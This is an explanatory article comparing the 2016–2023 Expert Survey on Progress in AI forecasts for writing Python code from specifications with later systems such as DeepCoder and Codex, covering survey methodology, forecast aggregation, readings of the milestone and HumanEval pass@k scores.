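# When AI learned to write code from specifications: researchers' survey forecasts compared with Codex and coding agents

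## What the surveys asked about writing code

In the Expert Surveys on Progress in AI, machine-learning researchers estimate when computers will be able to do particular things. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the first survey in 2016 with researchers at Oxford and Yale, and repeated it in 2022 and 2023. All three surveys covered human-level AI and its risks, as well as narrower tasks such as folding laundry, winning the World Series of Poker and writing a best-selling novel. Another task was writing short Python programs from a description of the desired result and a few examples. The researchers who answered in 2016 gave this a 50% chance of becoming possible within roughly eight to ten years.

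Forecasts about short programs can be checked sooner than forecasts about human-level AI, which may take decades to settle. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, who reported the first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), saw this as an advantage of the survey. Many of the tasks had predicted dates within ten years, and so would supply "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts". Using that evidence requires knowing who answered, how many people answered and exactly what the question required.

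### Who answered

All three surveys went by email to people with recent papers at leading machine-learning venues. The 2016 survey went to people who had published at the previous year's NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS) and ICML conferences. The 2022 survey drew on the same two conferences but included only a random half of the authors, because another team was surveying the other half. For 2023 the organisers added four venues (ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*) and offered each participant $50. The figures below come from the 2017 paper, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and, for 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

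| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | May 3 to June 28 | June 12 to August 3 | October 5 to 24 |
| Venues | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Researchers contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Responses | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Tasks on the list | 32 | 32 | 39 |

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a longer write-up of the first survey's results, reports that each researcher received four of the 32 tasks at random. With 352 respondents, that averages at most 44 answers per task. The task about the computer game StarCraft drew 24 answers, and the Python task drew 36. In 2023 each task drew about 250 answers.

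Thirty-six respondents is a small sample for a subject on which researchers disagree widely, and they had little time to think. The questionnaire, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, opens with an estimated median completion time of 12 minutes, and the tasks are in the fifth of its seven parts. Respondents were asked for their "current best guesses". The 2016 forecast for Python therefore combines a few dozen quick guesses from people who know the technology well and have no particular training in forecasting.

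It is harder to establish whether respondents resembled non-respondents. For 2016, Grace and colleagues compared respondents with 399 authors who had ignored the invitation. The respondents were somewhat more junior, with 8.6 years in the field against 11.1, a difference Grace and colleagues considered small. The same check in 2023 found a larger difference, with people who worked in industry 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. This hardly matters for the forecasts about laundry, but it might matter for those about code, since companies did much of the work on code-writing systems. That is a guess, because neither paper reports industry respondents' Python forecasts separately.

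The three surveys are comparable. Almost all the questions in 2022 were identical to those of 2016, and the Python wording stayed the same through 2023. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but this made little difference to the Python forecasts. Grace and colleagues found that the 50% dates from authors at the added venues and at the original two differed by about 0.4 years. The organisers kept every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI could already do it, and in 2023 added seven, several of them harder software tasks. A follow-up survey from 2019 is less useful here. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported its forecasts from 296 researchers at the same two conferences, but many of the questions had been reworded, so AI Impacts warns that much of the data is not directly comparable.

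### Code that sorts a list

The Python task is to write "concise, efficient, human-readable" code that carries out simple algorithms, or step-by-step procedures. The example is quicksort, a textbook algorithm for putting a list in order. The system has to write code that sorts, "rather than just being able to sort lists". It gets only a specification that defines a sorted list and several examples of lists "undergoing sorting by quicksort".

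To sort the list 4, 7, 1, 5, 2, quicksort first picks one number as a pivot, in this case the first number, 4. It splits the rest into two piles, the smaller numbers (1, 2) and the larger ones (7, 5). The 4 is now in its final place, between the piles. Quicksort then repeats the procedure on each pile. On the left, 1 is the pivot and 2 goes after it, giving 1, 2. On the right, 7 is the pivot and 5 goes before it, giving 5, 7. A pile with one number or none needs no sorting, so the process stops there, and the pieces join up as 1, 2, 4, 5, 7.

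In Python this takes seven lines:

```python
def quicksort(items):
    if len(items) <= 1:
        return items
    pivot = items[0]
    smaller = [x for x in items[1:] if x < pivot]
    larger = [x for x in items[1:] if x >= pivot]
    return quicksort(smaller) + [pivot] + quicksort(larger)
```

In the last line the function calls itself on the two piles and puts the pivot between the results.

Efficiency starts to matter when lists get long. On a million numbers in random order, quicksort makes tens of millions of comparisons, whereas a naive method that compares every number with every other makes about 500 billion. An experienced programmer would notice that the version above, though easy to read, loses this advantage when the list is already in order, because the first number is then always the smallest and one pile always stays empty. The survey doesn't specify how efficient the code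 must be.

### What the system has to go on

A specification describes a correct result but not how to reach it. For sorting, it could require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, with no number larger than the one after it. An input-output example shows a single case, such as the input 4, 7, 1, 5, 2 and the output 1, 2, 4, 5, 7. An execution trace records the steps between them, starting with the choice of 4 as the pivot and the split into two piles, and continuing down to the last single number.

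Every correct sorting method gives the same output for the same input, so no number of input-output examples can show that quicksort produced them, but a trace of the sorting steps can. The survey's phrase about lists "undergoing" sorting suggests traces, or at least snapshots of partly sorted lists. However, the questionnaire included no sample, and a hurried respondent could easily have pictured before-and-after pairs.

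The task list also had a separate sorting item, which is easy to confuse with the Python one. It asked when a machine would learn to sort lists of numbers "much larger than in any training set used", efficiently and without any hint about the form of the solution. The trained system would sort the lists itself rather than write a program to do it, so success would not settle the Python forecast. The item mentioned some neural networks from 2015 (a neural network is a program that adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its outputs fit its training data). Neural GPUs had learned to do addition on inputs well beyond their training sizes, but Neural Turing Machines had not managed the equivalent for sorting. Neural Programmer-Interpreters had, but only by training on stack traces, a kind of execution trace, which the item described as containing "a lot of information about the form of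 the solution". Forty-four people answered the sorting item in 2016, and their combined forecast was about two years earlier than the one for Python.

The systems that later wrote Python on request came out of different work. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. That text usually includes a great deal of source code, so a model given the opening of a program, or a description of one in English, can continue with code that fits. On its own, it does not run the code it writes. A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It edits files, runs commands and tests, receives the error messages, and revises its work, often over many rounds. Neither matches the system described in the survey, which had only a specification and some examples to work from, because a language model's training text probably included quicksort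 many times.

### What "feasible" means, and two ways of asking when

Respondents forecast when the task would become feasible, not when someone would build such a system. The questionnaire defined a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs in the field "could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to. Respondents were instructed to ignore whether any lab would choose to. A task can therefore become feasible without a product or paper appearing. When a lab does present a working system, the task was feasible by then at the latest, and quite likely some months earlier, when the lab could have started work and finished within a year.

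The surveys asked for dates in two ways, and each respondent got one of them. The fixed-probabilities framing asks how many years it will take until the task has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The fixed-years framing asks how likely the task is to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The text of the 2017 paper gives the middle figure as 25 years, but the questionnaire has 20.)

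In theory, the two framings are equivalent. Both ask how likely a person thinks it is that AI will be able to do a task by a given time, a probability that rises towards 100% as the years pass. One framing gives the probability and asks for the number of years, while the other gives the number of years and asks for the probability. Someone who thinks the chance will reach 50% after exactly ten years should answer "10 years" under the first framing and "50%" under the second.

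In practice, the two framings produced inconsistent answers. The clearest case is high-level machine intelligence, the surveys' term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts reports that in 2016, people asked when it would have a 50% chance gave a median answer of 40 years, while people asked for its chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%. The gap persisted in 2023, when the 50% date was 34 years away under the fixed-years framing and 17 years away under the other. Some respondents also misread the question. In 2023, Grace and colleagues excluded 555 answers from 206 participants because the probabilities fell over time, although the chance that something has happened by a given date cannot fall as the date gets later. They excluded another 117 from people who had apparently thought the three percentages should add up to 100.

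If the 36 people who answered the Python question in 2016 were split evenly between the two framings, about 18 saw each. It was unclear from the forecasting literature which framing is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues averaged over the two.

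## Working out the date researchers predicted in 2016

The 2016 survey has two 50% dates for the Python task, almost two years apart. The median answers give a 50% chance by the middle of 2026. The aggregate forecast, a single curve that Grace and colleagues built from everybody's answers, reaches 50% in the summer of 2024. Either could be called "the median prediction", so anyone measuring how early or late a system completed the task needs to know which one they are using.

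### The median answers

AI Impacts published the median answers for each framing. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, the medians for Python were 3 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for a 50% chance and 20 years for a 90% chance. Under the fixed-years framing, they were a 50% chance within 10 years, 79% within 20 and 90% within 50. The survey ran in May and June 2016, so the 10-year mark falls in May or June 2026.

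| Years from survey | Date | Fixed-probabilities framing | Fixed-years framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | mid-2019 | 10% | – |
| 10 | mid-2026 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | mid-2036 | 90% | 79% |
| 50 | mid-2066 | – | 90% |

The two groups agree on mid-2026, which is a little surprising given how widely the framings disagreed about human-level AI. They disagree about later dates: the people who named years reached 90% by 2036, while those who named probabilities reached it only at the 2066 mark. The fixed-years framing has no forecasts for years before 2026 because its questions didn't cover them.

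AI Impacts wrote that people "consistently give later forecasts" when they have to supply probabilities. Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities who scored the 2016 forecasts, thought "consistently" was too strong, and the published medians support him. In the group asked for years, the median for a 50% chance was exactly 10 years on 15 of the 32 tasks. The group asked for probabilities put the chance within 10 years below 50% for seven of those tasks, as AI Impacts' remark would suggest, above 50% for three, and at exactly 50% for five, including Python.

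Fifteen tasks had a median forecast of exactly 10 years, including transcribing noisy speech, assembling LEGO sets and composing a Top 40 song. Researchers probably didn't see all of these as equally far off, and more likely rounded to ten because they were in a hurry. The agreement between the two framings on Python is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially since each median comes from so few people.

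### From separate answers to one curve

The other figure comes from the table at the end of the 2017 paper, where Grace and colleagues list the Python task with 36 respondents and a "median" of 8.2 years. Counting from the survey dates gives a date between mid-July and early September 2024. The column heading is misleading because the figure is the 50% point of a curve that Grace and colleagues computed in three steps, not the middle respondent's answer.

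Grace and colleagues first fitted a continuous curve of probability against time to each person's three answers. Someone who answered 3, 10 and 20 years gave a 10% probability by year 3, 50% by year 10 and 90% by year 20. The curve they used was a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, which can be anywhere from zero to very long. Two numbers define each curve, a shape that determines how it bends and a scale that stretches it along the time axis. With a shape of 2, the curve describes the wait for two breakthroughs in succession, each equally likely to arrive in any year however long the wait so far, and the scale is the average wait for each.

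With a shape of 2 and a scale of 5.96 years, the chance that the task is feasible by year *t* is

1 − (1 + *t*/5.96) × e^(−*t*/5.96)

The curve reaches 10% at 3.2 years, 50% at 10.0 years and 90% at 23.2 years, close to the 3, 10 and 20 years the respondent named. At those times, the curve is at 9%, 50% and 85%.

The survey's fitting method was least squares, which picks the shape and scale that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the curve's probabilities and the respondent's. The curve above goes through the middle point to keep the arithmetic simple. A true least-squares fit would miss slightly at year 10 in order to come closer at year 20. (The respondent is imaginary, too. The medians of 3, 10 and 20 years come from sorting the answers to each part separately, and it's possible that nobody gave all three.)

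No choice of shape and scale would remove the gaps entirely. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that a curve with two adjustable numbers can match two of a respondent's points but not all three. He checked the individual fits from the 2023 survey and found most of them acceptable and some terrible. One person had given an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. When he replaced the gammas with curves that pass through all three points, the aggregate hardly changed. That is reassuring, but he was testing questions about human-level AI and whole occupations, and a few bad fits affect the aggregate more in a group as small as the one that answered the Python question.

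For each future year, Grace and colleagues then averaged the probabilities from everyone's curves. Having curves also let them average over the two framings.

A few respondents name enormous numbers of years, which can dominate an average. In the 2023 survey, Adamczewski reports, the median answer for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 70 years, but the mean was 784,000. Averaging probabilities instead of years limits each respondent's influence, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

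The last step was to find the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%. For Python, it does so at 8.2 years.

### Why averaging can bring the date forward

Half the people asked for a year answered 10 years or more, and half the people asked for a probability put the chance within 10 years at 50% or less. Combining their answers gives 8.2 years, which seems odd, but an example with two people shows how this can happen.

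Suppose one researcher gives AI an even chance of doing the task within 4 years and another gives it an even chance within 16. The midpoint of their answers is 10 years. If each forecast follows an exponential curve, which is a gamma with a shape of 1, the chance that AI still can't do the task halves every 4 years for the first researcher and every 16 for the second.

| Years from now | First researcher | Second researcher | Average |
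|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 16% | 33% |
| 7.4 | 72% | 28% | 50% |
| 10 | 82% | 35% | 59% |
| 16 | 94% | 50% | 72% |

The average of the optimist's and pessimist's curves reaches 50% after 7.4 years, 2.6 years before the midpoint of their answers. At that point, the optimist's curve, which rises faster, is 22 points above 50%, and the pessimist's is 22 points below. By year 10, the optimist's curve is further above 50% than the pessimist's is below it.

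The effect reverses at later dates. Once the optimist is nearly certain, any further rise in the average probability comes almost entirely from the pessimist, so the average takes 37 years to reach 90%. Averaging the two researchers' dates instead of their probabilities gives 90% after 33 years. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of research on merging forecasts, states the general rule that both methods give the same mean, but averaging dates gives a narrower spread. Here the mean wait is 14.4 years either way, although the 50% point is 10 years when averaging dates and 7.4 years when averaging probabilities.

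Adamczewski found the same pattern in the 2023 data. On all six questions he plotted, the averaged curve ran ahead of the median respondent's at first and fell behind later. Whether the 50% date comes out early depends on whether the two curves cross above or below 50%, so the result is not guaranteed. The five tasks from 2016 with a 50% point of exactly ten years in both framings make a convenient check:

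| Task | Median answers, both framings | Aggregate forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code | 10 years | 8.2 years |
| All Atari games, better than professional testers | 10 years | 8.8 years |
| Reading text aloud like a voice actor | 10 years | 9.0 years |
| Open-ended factual questions | 10 years | 9.8 years |
| Video of a scene from a new angle | 10 years | 11.6 years |

Four of the aggregate dates came out early, Python's by the most, and one came out late. The aggregate shows differences that the medians hide because it accounts for how far the other answers were from the middle one. For Python, the optimistic answers apparently influenced the aggregate more than the pessimistic ones.

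### Which figure to quote

The best argument for 2026 is that it comes directly from respondents' answers. It requires no assumptions about gamma curves, and an extreme answer has no more effect than any other answer on the same side of the median. The two framings also give the same year, subject to the caveat about rounding. Readers will correctly understand "the median researcher expected this by 2026", but not the same sentence with 2024.

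The 2024 estimate has the advantage of using all the answers, including the 10% and 90% ones and both framings. The curve also gives probabilities for dates the survey skipped. Levermore needed one of these when he scored the forecasts in early 2023. He wanted the probability the researchers had given each task after five and a half years, but the medians for Python were 10% at year 3 and 50% at year 10. He rounded down to 10%, and acknowledged that this penalised the researchers unfairly. The gamma curve above gives 24% at that point.

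The aggregate's weakness is that averaging probabilities in effect assumes the respondents are overconfident. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), a statistical analysis of such averages, shows that if each expert's own uncertainty is about right, the averaged curve is too spread out. Averaging can still be a good choice when the experts are overconfident, because the extra spread makes up for their narrow ranges. Machine-learning researchers may well be overconfident, though the evidence is only a hint from another question. AI Impacts found that their forecasts for human-level AI varied a great deal, yet more than half of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher. Adamczewski prefers the median but rates his confidence that it improves on averaging as "very low".

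The figure of 8.2 years looks accurate to about a month, but it comes from people who mostly thought in multiples of five or ten years. The table in the 2017 paper gives no margin of error for it. Grace and colleagues drew a timeline with the 25% and 75% dates for selected tasks, but Python was not one of them, so the paper gives no range for its aggregate Python forecast.

The choice of summary matters more for some other tasks. In *When do ML Researchers Think Specific Tasks will be Automated?*, Grace (2017) found that the median respondent expected 28 of the 32 tasks within ten years under one framing and 16 under the other. The aggregate forecasts give 20. She concluded that the guesses were "not super reliable" but better than nothing. The Python forecasts are fairly consistent by comparison, with less than two years between the earliest and latest 50% dates.

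There is therefore little downside to quoting both dates. A lead measured from mid-2026 is 1.8 years longer than one measured from 2024, and the survey cannot support a conclusion that depends on that difference.

An even chance by 2026 is compatible with a good chance of success much sooner, which even the pair of dates doesn't show. Adamczewski recommends never reducing these forecasts to the 50% year alone, and giving two points on the curve instead. For Python, the fixed-probabilities medians were 10% by mid-2019 and 90% by mid-2036. Someone who held those views in 2016 would have been mildly surprised by a working system in 2020, but could not fairly be called wrong. The 90% date is less reliable than the 10% date, since the other half of the respondents gave only a 79% chance by 2036.

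## Deciding what counts as meeting the Python milestone

Judging how early or late the forecast was means comparing the date researchers predicted with the date AI could first do the task. The second date depends on how strictly one reads the question. A strict reading is hard to test even now, and a loose enough one makes the forecast pointless, because in 2016 anyone could already find a working quicksort in Python with a search engine.

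### Concise, efficient and human-readable

These three requirements conflict. The shortest quicksort in Python is a single line, but LiteratePrograms' annotated code page, *Quicksort (Python)*, describes its one-line version as something that "isn't exactly efficient". In *Quicksort in One Line of Python*, the blogger oatzy (2020) explains that the one-liner chooses its pivot naively and creates new lists at every level, whereas a proper quicksort moves the numbers around inside the original list.

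The seven-line version shown earlier has both flaws. It even crashes on a list of more than about a thousand numbers that is already in order, because Python limits how deeply a function can call itself. Real implementations choose the pivot with more care, according to the tutorial site Real Python, often by taking a random element. That costs a few more lines:

```python
import random

def quicksort(items):
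    if len(items) <= 1:
        return items
    pivot = random.choice(items)
    smaller = [x for x in items if x < pivot]
    equal = [x for x in items if x == pivot]
    larger = [x for x in items if x > pivot]
    return quicksort(smaller) + equal + quicksort(larger)
```

This still creates new lists, but insisting on sorting in place would rule out code that most people find easier to read. A judge can check efficiency by timing the code. When a list doubles in length, quicksort should take slightly more than twice as long, while a method that compares every number with every other takes four times as long.

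Readability is harder to measure. The usual test of code-writing models is HumanEval, which OpenAI released with its Codex model in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The model writes a Python function from a short description, and the function must pass a set of tests. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a framework for documenting such evaluations, lists as a limitation that HumanEval doesn't test style or documentation. A high score therefore shows that the code works, but programmers would still need to read a sample to judge whether it is readable.

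The answer `return sorted(items)` meets all three requirements but should still fail. It calls Python's built-in sorting function, which uses a different algorithm called Timsort, so the system has implemented nothing. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a blog post on how to define such tests, calls this a degenerate solution. Its example is a book that a simple program called Racter wrote in 1984. The book technically made Racter a published author, but people were interested in it only because a computer had written it. For the Python task, a judge should forbid ready-made sorting functions.

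### How many algorithms are enough

The question refers to "simple algorithms like quicksort", in the plural, but doesn't specify how many. A single program would prove little, since quicksort is such a common exercise. Solving many easy problems might not meet the milestone either. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* introduced 974 short Python functions that entry-level programmers should be able to write, and many of those are probably easier than quicksort.

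*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match. It uses 20 well-known algorithms for working with graphs, text, numbers and data structures, though not quicksort. They range from Kadane's algorithm, which finds the run of consecutive numbers with the largest total, to Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, which isn't simple. About 20 algorithms from the easier end of that range would make a fair test, provided the system's developers didn't know in advance which ones to expect.

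### What "given only" limits

In the survey question, the system is "given only" a specification and several examples. This could limit just the user's prompt, or it could also limit the training data. A language model whose training data included quicksort can count only under the first reading.

Levermore took the phrase to refer to the prompt. In the discussion under *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, he replied to Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, who thought language models shouldn't count. Levermore argued that a limit on training would have been worded "trained only on". He compared the Python task with the StarCraft one, where the system has to win "given a video of the screen", which nobody would take to mean the system could never have trained on anything else.

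The questionnaire also gives him some support. The task about the board game Go requires a system to win while "training only on" as many games as the best human players have played, so the organisers could restrict training explicitly when they wanted to.

Other tasks on AI Impacts' list suggest the opposite. One is to translate speech in a new language "given only unlimited films with subtitles" in that language. The system plainly learns from the films, and a separate sentence allows it training data for other languages. Two more tasks explicitly allow training on other games, or on labelled images of other objects. The Python task includes no such permission. Under the item just before it, about learning to sort, training on stack traces counts as being "given" the form of the solution.

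There is also a simpler argument for limiting the training data. A system that could already have read thousands of quicksort implementations would need only the word "quicksort", not examples of lists undergoing sorting. The examples only make sense if the system has to work something out from them.

The phrase can't be completely literal, though, because nothing could learn Python from a definition of a sorted list and a few examples. The system must have learned some Python elsewhere. The most natural limit is that it can't have seen code for the algorithm it has to write.

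The organisers probably meant to limit training, but that is a guess, and what respondents understood is even less certain. Each respondent saw only four of the tasks, so someone who got the Python task had about a one-in-ten chance of also seeing any particular other task. The 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* did not resolve the ambiguity, because it used almost the same wording, including "given only".

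### Three readings

On the lenient reading, the system only has to write correct code for a familiar algorithm when asked. A hurried respondent might well have pictured the task this way, and this reading preserves the one contrast stated in the question, between writing code that sorts and merely sorting. But it barely separates writing code from looking it up, since a program that stored one quicksort and printed it on request would pass.

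The middle reading requires the system to do this reliably for many simple tasks, each described in words with a few examples. It accounts for the plural "algorithms" and prevents a system from passing by storing one answer. It also fits Levermore's view that "given only" describes the prompt. The main objection is that a model may have seen most of the algorithms before. A judge can reduce that problem by writing new tasks, but a model can still rely on memory when a new task closely resembles an old one.

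On the strict reading, the system has to infer the algorithm from the specification and execution traces, without having seen code for it. The examples then serve a purpose, and the task tests whether the system can discover an algorithm. *The Shape of a Program* (2026) treats learning from traces as a different problem from learning from inputs and outputs. *Program Synthesis from Partial Traces* (2025) points out a degenerate solution, in which a program matches every example trace by replaying it. The judge therefore has to try the code on new lists.

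*"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (Yin, 2024) proposes a test close to the strict reading. An AI is given a very large number of lists with their sorted versions and has to write a Python function that sorts about as efficiently as quicksort. It is allowed to know Python's syntax but must not have seen any program written by a person. The AI gets far more examples than in the survey's task, but they show only the lists before and after sorting, not the steps between.

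Applying this to a modern language model would mean removing the algorithm from its training data and retraining the model, which Zhao and colleagues consider too expensive. Instead, they used unlearning, which is further training to stop a model from recalling something specific. They made three small models unlearn each of 20 algorithms, then gave them problems that called for that algorithm, with tests and a time limit. Without hints, there were nine algorithms that no model recovered, even with 128 trials for each. Since unlearning may leave some knowledge behind, Zhao and colleagues treat the success rate as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent. A success after unlearning would suggest, but not prove, that the strict reading had been met.

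Another approach is to train on text that predates computers. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, gave HumanEval to models trained on text from before 1931, with a few example Python functions in the prompt. One problem supplied a function that shifts each letter five places forward in the alphabet and asked for its reverse. The model copied the line but changed the plus sign to a minus. The writer Robin Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, concluded that talkie can't really learn to program. Its training data is about as clean as the strict reading could require, but changing one sign is much easier than working out quicksort.

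### How often the code has to work

A system that usually fails can still produce an impressive example. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a 3% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 95%. Researchers call the share of problems solved at least once in *k* attempts pass@k, and it depends heavily on *k*. Lecture slides from Princeton University give Codex's score on HumanEval as 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 72.3% with 100.

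The survey sets no pass mark for the Python task and doesn't specify how many tries the AI gets. Its StarCraft task, by contrast, requires a win at least half the time. A 2021 question on the forecasting site Metaculus specified both the pass mark and the number of tries. Forecasters had to predict when an AI would get more than 80% of competition-level coding problems right at the first attempt.

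For the Python task, it makes sense to count the answers a system submits rather than its attempts. A programmer may write several drafts before submitting one, and a system should be free to do the same, as long as it chooses the final version using only the specification and examples. This is easy for sorting, because a program can check whether the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. Pass@100 is different because it counts a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts passes the hidden tests.

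The lenient reading requires only one good answer. The middle reading requires at least half the answers to be right, and 80% would leave little room for argument. The strict reading requires success on more than one algorithm, because a single success could be a fluke or the result of a leak in the training data. Second Thoughts similarly argues that the first few AI discoveries could be luck, but several across different fields would be strong evidence.

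### Which date to use

The easiest date to check is when a system's developers first show it in public, but the survey asked when a leading lab could do the task within a year, not when one would. Under Levermore's rule, a forecast therefore comes true if a lab has achieved the task, and said so publicly, within a year after the forecast date. So in early 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, he used the probabilities for five and a half years after it.

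His rule, applied in reverse, puts feasibility a year before the public demonstration. If a leading lab showed a working system in June 2022, the task would count as feasible from June 2021. Using the full year makes some sense, because eleven months before the demonstration the lab was less than a year from success. However, that success may have depended on a discovery that nobody had yet made, and it is a stretch to say that a lab "could" do something before anyone knew how.

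The milestone could also become feasible more than a year before the demonstration, if no lab had tried it or if one kept its results private. Levermore left GPT-4 out of his scoring because it wasn't public by his cut-off in February 2023, although he thought its capabilities had probably been fully developed by then. He acknowledged that this probably made his count of completed tasks too low.

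The public date is the better one to report, with the date a year earlier as an alternative. Subtracting a year always makes AI look further ahead of the forecast, so a claim that researchers were too cautious shouldn't depend on that subtraction.

| Reading | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Lenient: correct code for a familiar algorithm on request | One working program that the system wrote itself, without calling a ready-made sorting function |
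| Middle: reliable code for many simple tasks, from words and examples | Correct final answers on at least half of a varied set of tasks, and preferably 80%, with checks on speed and readability |
| Strict: the algorithm inferred from a specification and traces | Efficient, readable code that works on new inputs, for several algorithms, with good evidence that the training data contained no code for them |

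## Finding the first system that met it: from early program synthesis to Codex

In 2016, neural networks could learn to sort lists or help to write very short programs, but none could write a sorting program. By the summer of 2021, OpenAI's Codex was writing Python functions from a description and a few examples. It may have been the first system to meet the Python milestone, depending on how the milestone is interpreted and how much credit to give a model whose training data probably included quicksort thousands of times.

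### Sorting without code, and code without sorting

The survey's separate sorting item mentioned Neural Programmer-Interpreters, which learn from execution traces. In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas (2015) trained a network on traces of bubble sort, which sweeps through a list repeatedly and swaps any two neighbours in the wrong order. The traces recorded every comparison, swap and move along the list. After training on 64 traces for each list length from 2 to 20, the network could sort lists of up to about 60 single-digit numbers. On longer lists, its sweeps took the wrong number of steps.

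After training on eight traces, which give the correct next move at every step, the network sorted lists of 20 numbers almost perfectly. A more conventional network needed over 250 examples. Eight is a fair match for the survey's "several examples". A follow-up, *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (2017), also used traces as training data.

However, the network wrote no code. It output a series of actions, such as moving a pointer or swapping two numbers, and the procedure behind them existed only as numbers inside the network. The survey question explicitly rules out a system that can only sort lists, so this one fails on all three readings.

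Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016) made the same complaint in *DeepCoder* about the program-like networks of the time, which "do not generate human-readable source code". Their own system, published that November, generated readable code from five pairs of inputs and outputs supplied by the user. A neural network estimated how likely the target program was to contain each of 34 building blocks. An ordinary search program then tried combinations, starting with the most likely blocks, until one fitted all five pairs.

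One of their example programs keeps the negative numbers in a list, multiplies them by four, sorts them and reverses the result. Given 4, −7, 1, −5, −2, it returns −8, −20, −28. The network had to detect that the outputs are all negative, divisible by four and in descending order. On three-step programs, one search method took 80 milliseconds to solve a fifth of the test problems without the network's estimates and 1.3 milliseconds with them. The longest programs in the tests had five steps, and there were about ten billion possible programs of that length to search.

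DeepCoder comes closer to the survey question, but it wrote programs in a small language that Balog and colleagues had designed for the purpose, not in Python. Sorting was a built-in operation, so a program that sorts a list was a single instruction. Nobody could have written quicksort in the language, because it had no loops and no way for a program to call itself.

### GPT-3's accidental programming

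OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model it released in 2020, on general text and not specifically to write code. GPT-3 could still write simple programs from Python docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers put at the top of functions. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, by Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI, calls this ability "rudimentary". When the researchers later tested GPT models on 164 short programming problems, the models solved almost none.

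That score may slightly understate GPT-3's ability, because the model in the main comparison had 12 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), while the largest GPT-3 had 175 billion. On the lenient reading, one working program for a familiar algorithm is enough, and GPT-3 may well have written one in 2020, though a brief recollection from a year later is weak evidence for that date.

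### How OpenAI built and tested Codex

OpenAI published *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, its paper on Codex, on July 7, 2021. (According to an update on OpenAI's website, the company reused the name Codex in May 2025 for a coding agent, which is a different system.) Codex is a GPT model that OpenAI fine-tuned, or trained further, on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their projects. In May 2020, the company had collected 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million projects. It removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, which left 159 gigabytes.

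Chen and colleagues expected GPT-3's knowledge of English to help, since the prompts would be in English. To their surprise, models trained on the code from scratch performed just as well, though they took longer to train. Codex evidently learned most of what it needed from the GitHub data, which matters for the objection that it was only reproducing memorized code.

OpenAI researchers wrote HumanEval's 164 problems by hand. Published problems would have been a poor test because Codex was trained on code from GitHub, which already contained solutions to many of them. For example, more than ten public projects there contain solutions to problems from the competition site Codeforces.

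A HumanEval prompt consists of a function's first line, known as its signature, and a docstring that often includes worked examples. The survey's task would look like this in the same format:

```python
def quicksort(items):
    """Return the numbers in ascending order, using quicksort.
    >>> quicksort([4, 7, 1, 5, 2])
    [1, 2, 4, 5, 7]
    """
```

The model writes the rest of the function. OpenAI ran the function on tests the model had not seen, an average of 7.7 per problem, and counted the answer as correct only if it passed them all. The prompt contains a description in words and a few examples, which is close to what the middle reading requires, but it doesn't contain the execution traces that the strict reading requires.

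The problems vary widely in difficulty. Codex had a 90% chance of writing a correct function to add 1 to every number in a list, but a 17% chance of writing one to add up the odd numbers in even positions. When given a function that scrambles text by rotating letters in groups of three, it had a 0.5% chance of writing a correct function to unscramble the text.

### Counting successes with pass@k

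To measure how much repeated attempts help, Chen and colleagues had Codex write 200 answers to each problem and counted the correct ones. They then calculated the chance that *k* answers, picked at random from the 200, would include at least one correct answer. If *c* of *n* answers are correct, this is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* answers from *n*. The fraction is the share of picks that contain only wrong answers. The reported score is the average over all 164 problems.

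Suppose a model writes five answers to a problem and two are correct. There are ten ways to pick two answers, and both are wrong in three of them, so pass@2 is 70%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, with *p* estimated as two fifths, gives 64%. This is too low because the formula allows for picking the same wrong answer twice.

| Model | One answer | Best of 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (12 billion parameters) | about 0% | about 0% |
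| GPT-Neo | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S | 37.7% | 77.5% |

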